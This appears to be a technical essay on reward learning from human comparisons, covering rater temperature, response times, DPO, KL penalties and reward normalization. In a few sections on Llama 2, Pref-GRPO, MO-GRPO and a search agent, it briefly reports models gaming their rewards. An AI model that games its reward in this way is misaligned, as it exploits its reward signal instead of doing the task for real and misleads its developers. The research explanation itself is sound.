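The first rater has the stronger preference and the second is more cautious. We can recover v and a from the data. Because tanh(av) equals 2p − 1, dividing 2p − 1 by the mean time gives v/a. Half the log-odds gives av. Multiplying these two results gives v², and dividing av by v/a gives a². For the second rater, v/a is 0.25 and av is 1, so v is 0.5 and a is 2. A tied pair would give the boundary a more directly, because its mean time is a², which is 1 for the first rater and 4 for the second.

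The same calculation distinguishes Bea from Carl. Bea's temperature of 1 corresponds to a boundary of 0.5, and Carl's temperature of 0.5 corresponds to a boundary of 1. Both choose late coffee over spilled coffee 98% of the time, but Bea takes 0.12 time units on average to decide, while Carl takes 0.48.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, estimate preferences from the ratio of the average choice, coded +1 or −1, to the average response time. They applied this method to an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. For each person, they fitted the model to 100 choices and predicted another 40, with an average error rate of 6%. Using response times improved the predictions and raised the estimated discount factors, so people appeared more patient than in estimates based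 on choices alone.

Response times will probably help most when choices are nearly unanimous. In a drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, drifts of 5 and 10 both lead to the better option more than 99.99% of the time, but the mean response times are 0.2 and 0.1. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of an estimate from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their estimator, which also uses response times, avoids this exponential growth. Their experiments confirm the advantage, but they simulated the response times from the drift-diffusion model.

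Real raters' drift may not be proportional to the reward gap. They would reject the clip with the scratched car quickly and almost unanimously because the scratch is easy to see, so response times would not correct the very large penalty inferred from choice frequencies.

Raters also spend time on things other than deciding, which psychologists call non-decision time. If the first rater in the table takes an extra 2.3 time units to watch the clips, the measured mean rises from 0.76 to about 3.05 and the rater looks the same as the second one. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, but for text it may depend on the text. Their estimator limits the effect of small errors in the assumed non-decision time.

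### The unit that stays conventional

The table assumes that both raters have the same amount of noise in their evidence. If s is the standard deviation of this noise per unit of time, the general formulas are

log(p/(1 − p)) = 2av/s²,

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²).

Multiplying v, a and s by the same number doesn't change the choices or the response times. The second rater could therefore have a drift of 1, a boundary of 4 and a noise of 2. In that case, the two raters care equally, but the second has noisier evidence and compensates by being more cautious.

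*Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors* (2023) describes the usual remedy, fixing s at 1. In *The overconstraint of response time models*, Donkin, Brown and Heathcote explain that all models of this family need one such fixed parameter, and argue that the traditional way of fixing it constrains them too much. Fixing s for one rater is a convention, but also setting it to 1 for a second is a substantive assumption that the two raters have equally noisy evidence. The comparison between Bea and Carl depends on that assumption.

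Even with s fixed at 1, the size of v depends on the unit of time. Noise accumulates to a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7, over 60 seconds, so changing from seconds to minutes while keeping s at 1 multiplies every drift by 7.7 and divides every boundary by 7.7. A reward of 3 on this scale can therefore be interpreted only if the unit of time is known.

Two papers make different but compatible claims about what response times can determine. Sawarni and colleagues treat the boundary a as known in their main analysis. When it is unknown, they estimate only the reward divided by a, which they consider sufficient for standard machine learning tasks. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) states that response times determine both the boundary and the scale of utility. The ratio of average choice to average time gives only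 v/a, but the choice frequencies also give av, and the two together determine v and a once s is set to 1.

Fixing the boundaries separates reward size from rater consistency by assumption. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) places them at ±½ for every rater, which makes the log-odds equal to v and so sets T to 1. It uses response times instead to let a trained model adapt to new raters whose rewards it could not learn from choices alone.

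### Averaging over anonymous raters

Many data sets do not record who gave which answer. If raters disagree, pooling their choices can reverse the sign of the estimated reward difference. Suppose 40% of raters have a drift of 3 towards A, the other 60% have a drift of 1 towards B, and all have a boundary of 1. The average drift is 0.6 towards A. But almost all of the first group choose A and 88% of the second group choose B, so A wins only 47% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices would give B the higher reward.

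Echenique and colleagues show how to recover the average drift even if each anonymous rater answers only once. They first estimate the common boundary from the fastest answers. Over very short times, noise moves the balance of evidence much more than drift does, so the share of very fast answers depends mainly on the distance to the boundary. They then use this estimate to replace each answer with a number that depends on its response time, and the average of these numbers converges to the average drift.

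The method assumes that all raters have the same boundary, which the researchers describe as equivalent to a common temperature in the Bradley–Terry model. Response times let the learner estimate this shared value and add up preferences of different strengths, but the method still depends on the assumption that the boundary is shared. The researchers acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time. Accidental clicks can also distort an estimate that relies on the fastest answers.

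In simulations, the new estimator's error kept falling as the data grew, while the Bradley–Terry model's error levelled off. Another test used 13,793 choices by 98 people between sooner and later payments. The target was an average of separate Bradley–Terry fits for each person, and the estimates were compared with it by cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of weights and ignores their length. With 5,000 answers, the new estimator reached about 0.998, while the pooled Bradley–Terry model stayed at about 0.993 to 0.994. This is evidence about the shape of the rewards, but their scale could not be checked because the target itself came from choices.

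### Rankings by response time

*ResponseRank* assumes less about response time, requiring only that faster answers tend to mean larger reward gaps within a group of similar comparisons. A group might contain all of one rater's answers, so that a habitually slow rater does not seem indifferent to everything. The method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial last entry with a gap of zero. It then trains the reward function to make this order likely.

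The probability of an order comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which applies Boltzmann choice repeatedly. The model picks the first entry from the whole list, the second from what remains, and so on. For two comparisons whose chosen options lead by Δ₁ and Δ₂, the probability that the first ranks higher is

exp(Δ₁)/(exp(Δ₁) + exp(Δ₂) + 1) × exp(Δ₂)/(exp(Δ₂) + 1),

where each 1 is exp(0), for the artificial entry. Gaps of 2 and 1 give the observed order a probability of 49%, and gaps of 1 and 2 give it only 22%, so training pushes the faster answer towards the larger gap. The zero entry makes negative gaps unlikely and so keeps the chosen option ahead. In a group with a single comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with T equal to 1.

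This value of T is again a convention, and the fitted size of the rewards reflects noise in both the time rankings and the choices. The researchers therefore test whether the method learns relative sizes. They use the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the true and learned absolute reward gaps over random pairs. Multiplying all learned rewards by ten does not change this correlation.

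On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full data set with only 61% to 83% of the data. The advantage was largest where the times were least noisy. Shuffling the times lowered performance, so the benefit came from the information in them.

The version with real response times performed poorly on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, with four annotations per comparison. One possible reason is that annotators also spent time rating the strength of their preference, judging several categories and writing justifications.

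Agreement among the four annotators worked better as a sign of preference strength. Using it raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. The annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement can improve the shape of the learned reward when each annotator answers only once. But it is itself a choice frequency, so four consistent annotators with weak preferences would agree as often as four noisy ones with strong preferences.

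The experiments also included four simulated control tasks, which used the true difference in return as the sign of preference strength. The learned rewards and the resulting policies generally improved, but with five runs per setting, the differences were often within the margin of error.

### Asking for amounts

A researcher can also ask raters how much better one option is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that language model training needs this information. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100, and model B improves spelling or style on two other prompts, which is worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is far better overall. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only data on which response is better can always find the most preferred model among those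 available.

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem treats each answer as a noiseless report of a preference, so it does not contradict the results on Boltzmann noise, where repeated answers reveal the ratios between reward gaps. They reject using repeated answers this way for two other reasons. Raters are nearly unanimous about both an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice, so, as in the scratched car example, their answers hide the difference in importance. Most data sets also contain only one answer per pair, which is not enough to calculate a frequency.

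The conflict between prompts occurs in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a language model on preferences. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it started. Training had favored some prompts over others without any data on which mattered more.

One proposal is to ask raters what they would pay to replace one response with the other. The learner then fits the reward gap for each pair to the stated amounts by least squares, without a link function or temperature. If the errors in the amounts average out to zero, a noisy rater's amounts are more scattered than a consistent rater's but have the same average. The average therefore measures the reward gap separately from the noise, which appears in the scatter. If money matters equally to Bea and Carl, Bea would name twice as much as Carl on average when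 asked about late and spilled coffee.

Choices that involve money can give the same unit. A researcher can raise the discount on a spilled coffee until the rater is indifferent between it and a clean cup at full price. That discount measures the reward gap between the two in euros and does not depend on T.

Amounts in euros are an absolute scale for one person if every euro is worth the same to that person, which Whitfill and Slocum assume. As the example of Dora showed, they are not a common scale for people who value money differently. The amounts in this study were also hypothetical. Raters divided a fixed budget among the prompts, which limits how far one rater's amounts can exceed another's.

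Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people, who reported that naming an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing. Before pooling the judgements, the researchers divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, arguing that a reward function can be multiplied or divided by any constant without loss. That is true for a single rater, because only the unit changes. But dividing each rater's amounts by a different constant makes everyone's amounts vary equally, which removes the difference between Bea and Carl.

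A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 56% smaller than a model trained only on choices. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal. It is weaker evidence that choices misrepresent the ratios, because a model trained only on choices has no information about the unit of the amounts, and a wrong unit alone increases the error. The researchers also argue against the Bradley–Terry model because the amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would. But the logistic distribution in that model describes the noise in judging a single pair, and the model allows the gaps to have any distribution across pairs. In practice, training with the amounts led to better scores on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which compares the answers of language models.

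### Raters who use the same numbers differently

Rating scales without a currency are easier to use, but a score of 80 out of 100 can mean different things to different people. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studies this in PRISM, a data set in which people from 75 countries scored the responses of language models from 0 to 100. Some raters use the whole range, others compress their scores into a small part of it, and some give higher scores overall. Raj describes each rater by a straight line,

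score = slope × reward + offset + error,

where the reward comes from a single model trained on everyone's preferences.

An offset shifts all of a rater's scores equally, so it cancels in the difference between two responses' scores. A slope multiplies every difference in reward, so a reward gap of 2 appears as 20 points for a rater whose slope is 10 and as 10 points for a rater whose slope is 5.

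Raj fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 raters and then moved each estimate towards the average, by more for raters with less data. The typical error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with one line for all raters, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 with the adjusted lines. In a second data set, of harmfulness ratings, the error was 9.7% lower with the adjusted lines than with one line for all raters.

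These results show that raters use the scale differently, but most of the difference seems to lie in the offsets. Much of the improvement remained when Raj shuffled the rewards, which leaves the offsets informative but makes the slopes meaningless. The slopes added a smaller gain. Demographic data could not replace the individual estimates. Of six rater characteristics, only gender was clearly related to the offset, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

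The correction leaves each rater's ranking unchanged as long as the slope is positive. In Raj's test, 68.3% of preferences were predicted correctly with or without it. The correction matters when someone averages scores across raters or trains a model on the size of the differences between scores.

The slope also brings back the original ambiguity, because doubling a rater's rewards and halving the slope leaves every score the same. If one rater scores two trajectories 40 points apart and another scores them 20 points apart, the first may care twice as much about the difference or may only use more of the scale. Raj attributes the whole difference to the use of the scale, because the model gives all raters the same reward function. Having everyone score a few items of known value would measure the slopes directly, if raters use the scale the same way for those items as for their own values.

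## One wrong temperature for every comparison: when rescaled rewards matter

Most reward learners neither calibrate their raters nor record response times. They assume a value for the rationality coefficient β, usually 1, and apply it to every comparison. Let β* be the raters' true coefficient and β̂ the one the learner assumes, both defined relative to the designer's intended unit of reward. If the Bradley–Terry model is otherwise correct and the number of answers is unlimited, a wrong β̂ multiplies every learned reward gap by β*/β̂.

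### How a wrong coefficient rescales the rewards

Take a pair with a true gap of Δ. Raters prefer the better option with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β*Δ)). The learner looks for the gap Δ̂ whose predicted probability, q = 1/(1 + exp(−β̂Δ̂)), makes the answers most likely. The average log-likelihood of an answer is

p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q).

Its derivative with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. The two exponents must therefore be equal, so β̂Δ̂ = β*Δ and

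Δ̂ = (β*/β̂) Δ.

The learner can meet this condition for all pairs at once by multiplying the true reward function by β*/β̂. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes the same step, that when rewards are unrestricted, the fit is best exactly when the modelled choice probabilities equal the true ones for every pair. The result changes if the size of the rewards is limited or the sample is small.

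For the coffee robot with true returns of 0, 2 and 3 and a β* of 1, the learner obtains:

| Assumed β̂ | Spilled | Late | On time | Predicted: late over spilled | Predicted: on time over late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 88% | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 88% | 73% |

If the learner assumes the raters are more rational than they are, it shrinks the rewards, because it takes their disagreement about a pair as a sign that the two options are almost equally good. If it assumes they are less rational than they are, it inflates the rewards, because it takes a modest majority as a sign of a large gap. The shape of the rewards and the predictions are the same in every row, so collecting more answers would never reveal the mistake. The derivation only requires that β multiply the gap inside the link function, so it also holds for the normal and Laplace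 links.

### The matching theorems for demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behavior instead of from comparisons. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which mistakes about the person are harmless, meaning that the learned reward function is certain to rank all policies by expected return in the same order as the true one. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of a positive scale factor, potential-based shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible next states that leave its expected reward unchanged.

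Their Theorem 3.2 assumes a person picks each action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the highest expected return still available after that action. A wrong β is the only harmless mistake in this model. As in the algebra above, multiplying all rewards by β*/β̂ also multiplies Q by that factor, which cancels the error in β. Theorem 3.4 gives the same result for a person who maximizes reward plus α times the entropy of their actions, a measure of how evenly they spread their choices. Here a wrong α is harmless, since multiplying α and the rewards by the same number only rescales the objective.

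A wrong discount rate can distort the learned reward. Suppose the true rate is 0.90 and the learner assumes 0.91. Potential-based shaping at the assumed rate adds 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, and the learner treats this change as irrelevant. The added term equals 0.90Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is irrelevant at the true rate, plus 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the learned reward can contain a bonus of 10 for every step into that state, and this bonus can change which policy is best.

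Errors about the environment's dynamics have a similar effect. If the learner believes that an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, it can add 1,000 to the reward for one and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the other without changing the predicted behaviour. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49% respectively, these changes raise the action's expected reward by 20. By Theorem 3.7, neither kind of error is harmless in all but trivial environments, even if the learned reward only has to produce the right optimal policies.

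Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that small errors in these quantities need not lead to similar policies, contrary to what they had first presumed. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the same ordering of policies. However close the assumed discount rate is to the true one, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, whereas an error of any size in β leaves the distance at 0. These worst cases depend on very large added terms like the ones above. A learner biased toward small rewards would avoid such terms, and Skalse and Abate expect that restricting the possible rewards could help.

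None of these theorems covers comparisons, but the formula Δ̂ = (β*/β̂)Δ gives the matching result for the temperature. A wrong temperature multiplies the gaps between all complete trajectories by one positive number, so the expected returns of any two policies keep their order. The other theorems do not carry over as easily. A learner that fits comparisons doesn't need to know the dynamics, because it adds up rewards along clips it can see. A wrong discount rate can still cause errors by giving the steps of longer clips the wrong weights.

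Finding optimal policies from demonstrations is less sensitive to errors in the choice model. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model finds the right optimal policies whenever the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes, whatever the exact probabilities. For comparisons, knowing which option wins more often is not enough, as the example with the safe and the risky action showed.

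If an agent only maximizes the learned reward, only the ordering of policies matters. Skalse and Abate note that someone who knows how a learned reward will be used can choose a stricter test, which is whether two rewards give the same result in that use. In several common uses, a reward that is wrong only in scale fails this test.

### Training with a penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers who train a language model on learned rewards usually start with a model that already writes well, called the reference model, and penalize departures from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the learned reward is accurate only for text like the reference model's, and without the penalty the model might produce the same few high-scoring answers every time.

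Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives response y to some prompt, and π(y) the probability under the new model. The new model should maximize

average reward − λ · (sum over all y of π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the reference, and the weight λ sets the price of departing. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

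where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y), which gives λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z, and substitute it into the objective. What remains is λ log Z minus λ times the divergence of π from π*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the maximum.

This is Boltzmann choice with λ as the temperature, starting from the reference model's probabilities instead of equal ones. Only the ratio r/λ enters, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, with a true gap of 1, and set λ to 0.5:

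| β* | β̂ | Learned gap | Log-odds of the trained model | Better answer chosen | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 |

The divergence in this example cannot exceed 0.69, which a model reaches if it always gives the same answer. The designer wanted the 88% policy, but when raters are twice as consistent as assumed, the divergence rises to most of that maximum, as if λ had been 0.25.

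When β̂ is 1, the trained model's odds are the reference odds times the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. The reward drops out of this formula, so how far the model moves depends on the raters' frequencies. If a company replaces raters like Ana with raters like Carl, who has the same values but is twice as consistent, its model will depart further from the reference unless the company also doubles λ.

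*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* derives a version of the formula for responses written in several steps. Its exponent replaces the reward with the value of each next step, which includes later rewards and penalties. That value also doubles if rewards and penalty weight both double, so a wrong temperature has the same effect. The percentages in the table hold for the exact optimum, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that practical algorithms optimize approximations to this objective.

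The penalty can also limit the damage from errors in the reward. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, credits it with reducing reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores from the reward model and low ones from people. Inflated rewards unintentionally weaken this protection. *Llama 2* used penalty weights of only 0.01 or 0.005, depending on the size of the model. At λ = 0.01, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the reference odds by e¹⁰⁰, so the optimal policy would almost always choose the one with the higher reward of our two equally likely answers, at any plausible temperature. The scale would then matter when rewards are nearly equal, and for how unlikely a response must be under the reference model before the penalty outweighs its reward.

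A designer can avoid this dependence by limiting the divergence instead of penalizing it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the two formulations have the same solution for a suitable λ. But with a fixed limit, the solution does not depend on the scale of the rewards, because doubling all rewards does not change which of the allowed policies has the highest average reward. With a limit of 0.33, the model in the table would choose the better answer 88% of the time for all three kinds of rater.

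The same paper mentions recent large training runs for reasoning that drop the penalty. The runs it describes in detail used rewards computed by rules, such as whether an answer is correct, so they provide little evidence about rewards learned from comparisons.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for π* into a method that needs no separate reward model. Since r(y) equals λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant for the prompt, the gap between two responses to one prompt is λ times a margin m,

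m = log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)),

in which the constant has cancelled. Put this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula, and the raters' answers train the language model directly. Each comparison contributes a loss of log(1 + exp(−bm)), where y₁ is the preferred response. Papers call the coefficient b "β", although it is not the rationality coefficient.

Rafailov and colleagues set the rationality coefficient to 1, so their b equals λ. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, keeps the raters' noise in the derivation and finds that b is λ divided by the temperature. A b of 0.1 can mean a λ of 0.1 with a temperature of 1, or a λ of 0.5 with a temperature of 5. Both pairs give the same loss, so λ and the temperature cannot be determined separately from the data.

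With unlimited answers and a model flexible enough to fit them, m becomes the raters' log-odds divided by b. At b = 0.5, the three kinds of rater in the table again lead to 88%, 98% and 73%. To get the intended 88% from raters with a β* of 2, the designer would have to set b to 1. Direct preference optimization therefore still depends on the assumed temperature, even though it has no explicit reward.

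In actual training, b has another effect. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is b/(1 + exp(bm)) in size, which is b/2 at the start, when the model still equals the reference. A small b should allow a large departure from the reference, but it also makes each update small. Kruzhilov treats training as over once the slope falls below some tolerance τ, which gives a final margin of

m = (1/b) log(b/τ − 1).

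If b is less than 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the model hardly changes. The margin is largest when b is about 4.6τ and shrinks as b increases further.

Kruzhilov tested this on a model with four billion parameters, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The model stayed close to the reference at the smallest values of b, 0.0005 and 0.001. The divergence per token reached 0.83 at b = 0.002 but only 0.54 at b = 0.01. These results fit the prediction, since estimates of τ near 0.0006 imply a dead zone up to about 0.0012 and a peak near 0.0028. Adaptive optimizers partly hide the effect because they rescale their own steps.

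The loss doesn't measure how far a model has moved either, because it depends only on the product bm. A margin of 100 at b = 0.01 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 at b = 0.02. In two runs with these coefficients and matching learning rates, the validation losses were almost identical, but the divergences from the reference differed by a factor of about 3. The models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well they follow instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by b and subtracting a constant, which removes b from the size of the first updates without changing the optimum. This separates b from the learning rate but not λ from the temperature. The experiments used small models and trained only a limited set of added parameters.

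### Hand-written costs and fixed thresholds

In penalized training, a wrong reward scale makes the model give the better answer too much or too little probability. If a hand-written penalty is also added to the reward, the wrong scale can make the worse answer more likely than the better one.

*AutoRule* (2025) describes a length penalty of this kind. The designer subtracts

½ · (length/300) − ½

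from the reward, so a response at the target length of 300 costs nothing and one twice as long costs 0.5. Suppose the longer of two such responses is better by 0.4 in the designer's unit. The shorter one should win, by 0.1. If β* is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the learned gap is 0.8 and the longer response wins by 0.3. The theorems on the ordering of policies give no protection here, because only one of the two terms in the sum has the wrong scale.

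In *Text2Touch* (2025), a language model wrote the rewards for a robot hand that manipulates objects by touch. Earlier work had added a fixed bonus for success to such rewards, but their scale varied so widely that no single bonus suited them all. *Text2Touch* instead let the language model set the size of the bonus, and of a penalty for failing early, in its reward formula. Without this change, none of the rewards it wrote led to success. Rewards learned from comparisons have the same weakness, because their scale varies with the raters' consistency.

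One remedy is to have the raters judge the cost too, so that its weight relative to the other rewards becomes part of the reward's shape. This works for costs that raters can see and care about, but less well for costs that fall on someone else, such as the electricity bill for long answers.

Thresholds also depend on the scale. The Llama 2 developers trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. For prompts not already marked as risky, they used the helpfulness score unless the safety score was below 0.15, in which case they used the safety score. The scores had passed through the logistic function, so 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of −1.73. A response with a raw safety score of −1 has a final score of 0.27 and passes. If the same comparisons had produced rewards twice as large, its raw score would be −2 and its final score 0.12, and it would fail.

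Thresholds also require a zero point, which comparisons between responses to one prompt don't determine. The developers got around both difficulties by checking their threshold of 0.15 against labelled examples. On Meta's own safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, and it caught 55% of all the unsafe ones. A threshold checked this way is sound for the reward model it was checked on, but it becomes unreliable if the developers retrain that model with more consistent raters or a different β̂ and keep the old threshold.

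### Normalizing rewards before training

Practitioners rescale the learned rewards to a standard spread and seldom try to find the right temperature. Using β̂ instead of β* multiplies every learned reward by β*/β̂, and it multiplies their standard deviation by the same factor. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation therefore gives the same result for every β̂.

Deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the rewards, as *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out. The researchers normalized the rewards every 100,000 steps to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value they found by trial. The Llama 2 developers standardized their scores partly to balance them with the penalty. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) ran the initial language model on all the training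 prompts, then used the mean and spread of each reward model's scores to make scores comparable across reward models.

In the two-answer example, the standard deviation of the rewards is half the gap between them, so dividing by it gives a gap of 2 whether the learned gap was 0.5, 1 or 2. For all three kinds of rater, the model then chooses the better answer 98% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 88% of the time at λ = 1. Normalization makes the outcome predictable, but the designer still has to choose λ, now measured in standard deviations of reward.

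Dividing all rewards by a single factor changes only their scale, which the comparisons had not determined anyway. If the designer had measured the scale by calibration or by asking for amounts of money, normalization would discard that measurement. The new unit also depends on which responses were used to compute the standard deviation. If the initial model's answers are all of similar quality, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes any given difference in quality count for more against the penalty. Two projects with the same reward model and the same λ can therefore penalize departures from the initial model differently relative to reward.

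Setting the mean to zero is a further choice. Because the Atari clips all had 25 steps, this choice also set the constant added to the reward at each step. Knox and colleagues showed that such a constant can reverse an agent's objective.

#### A separate factor for every prompt

Many language-model developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) applies GRPO to rewards learned from comparisons, for open-ended tasks where no program can check the answer. GRPO usually also divides the difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. This removes the error in β̂ as well, but it changes the shape of the rewards because the divisor differs for each prompt.

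Suppose two responses to one prompt have rewards of 0 and 0.01, and two responses to another have rewards of 0 and 10. After the division, both pairs become −1 and +1. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a spelling error would then count for as much as correcting dangerous medical advice. The division removes any information the choice frequencies had provided about the size of such differences.

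The division also magnifies errors in the reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each learned reward as a true value plus noise. When the true values in a group are close together, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by it makes the noise as large as real differences would be. Leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses with a Bradley–Terry reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports the same problem in image generation, where reward models give similar pictures nearly equal scores. Training then optimized for meaningless differences and ended in reward hacking.

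#### Several rewards in one sum

When developers add several rewards together, the one with the largest spread dominates. *MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a translation model that learned to write readable text while ignoring whether it matched the original, because readability scores varied more. Normalizing each reward before adding them prevents this and makes the result independent of each reward's scale.

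*GDPO* (2026) adds that normalizing only the sum of the rewards loses information. Suppose there are two criteria, and the first response meets neither while the second meets one. Normalizing the sum gives them −0.71 and +0.71, and it would give the same values if the second response met both. Normalizing each reward separately gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the second response meets both criteria, so meeting both counts for more than meeting one. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) uses this method to combine a Bradley–Terry reward for attractive images with an accuracy checklist scored in zeros and ones. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score, but combining them raised both. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a similar scheme for three rewards.

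Rescaling rewards to equal spreads is still a choice about how much each one matters. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports that normalizing each reward separately made a search agent worse, because correctness then counted no more than avoiding redundancy. A plain sum had also failed, as the agent collected the minor rewards while its accuracy fell. Giving the minor rewards only for correct answers worked. This rule explicitly puts correctness first, which neither the raw nor the standardized scales had done.

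## A wrong temperature when reward size is restricted or data are few

A learner can compensate for a wrong β̂ by multiplying all its rewards by β*/β̂, but only if it can scale them freely. Many learners can't, because they squeeze the reward network's output into a fixed range, consider only reward functions of one size, use a prior that makes large rewards unlikely, or penalize large rewards in the training loss. A wrong β̂ can then distort the shape of the rewards. When answers are few, it also affects how strongly the learner reacts to a single mistaken answer.

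### A bound on the returns

Suppose three trajectories have true returns of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, and the raters have a β* of 4. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 97.3% of the time and A to C 98.2% of the time. A learner that assumes a β̂ of 1 would need returns of 4, 3.6 and 0 to reproduce these frequencies. But its designer knows that the true returns lie between 0 and 1, and has limited the learned returns to that range. The largest possible gap is then 1, so the learner cannot predict a frequency above 73%.

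With unlimited answers, the best fit gives A a return of 1 and C a return of 0, as far apart as the range allows. B's return depends on two opposing pulls, each equal to the observed preference frequency minus the predicted one. If B is also at 1, the comparison with C pulls it up by 0.973 − 0.731 = 0.242, and the comparison with A pulls it down by 0.599 − 0.500 = 0.099. When raters see all pairs equally often, the upward pull is larger, so B stays at 1. The learner therefore gives A and B the same return, although raters prefer A 60% of the time.

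Other values of β̂ lead to these returns, with C set to 0:

| Assumed β̂ | A | B | C | Predicted: A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 50.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.91 | 0 | 56% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 60% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 60% |

An overestimate of β doesn't distort the shape of the rewards, because it shrinks them and smaller rewards still fit within the allowed range. An underestimate requires larger rewards, which the range excludes. Any β̂ below about 1.9 completely removes the preference for A. The result also depends on how often raters see each pair. At a β̂ of 1, B's reward falls below A's only if raters see the pair A and B more than about 2.5 times as often as the pair B and C.

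An agent that treats A and B as equal loses at most 0.1 here, but the error affects the best trajectories, which a well-trained agent has to choose between. More answers do not correct the error, though the designer can notice it because the learner predicts 73% agreement on pairs where raters agree 97% or 98% of the time. An error that only rescales the rewards does not cause this mismatch.

A penalty discourages large rewards without forbidding them, so its effect shrinks as raters give more answers. Suppose raters prefer one clip to another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2 when β̂ is 1, and training subtracts half the squared gap from the log-likelihood. If the observed frequency stays at 88%, the learned gap is 1.17 after 10 answers, 1.84 after 100 and 1.98 after 1,000.

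### What one mistake does to the odds

With few answers, overestimating β can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a learner considers only two rewards, the true one and its negative. A rater compares two trajectories whose true rewards differ by 1 and mistakenly picks the worse one. The probability of this answer is 1/(1 + exp(β̂)) under the true reward and 1/(1 + exp(−β̂)) under its negative. Their ratio is exp(−β̂), so the mistake divides the odds of the true reward by 2.7 when β̂ is 1 and by about 22,000 when β̂ is 10. If earlier evidence favoured the true reward by 100 to 1, the odds are still 37 to 1 in its favour in the first case, but 220 to 1 against it in the second.

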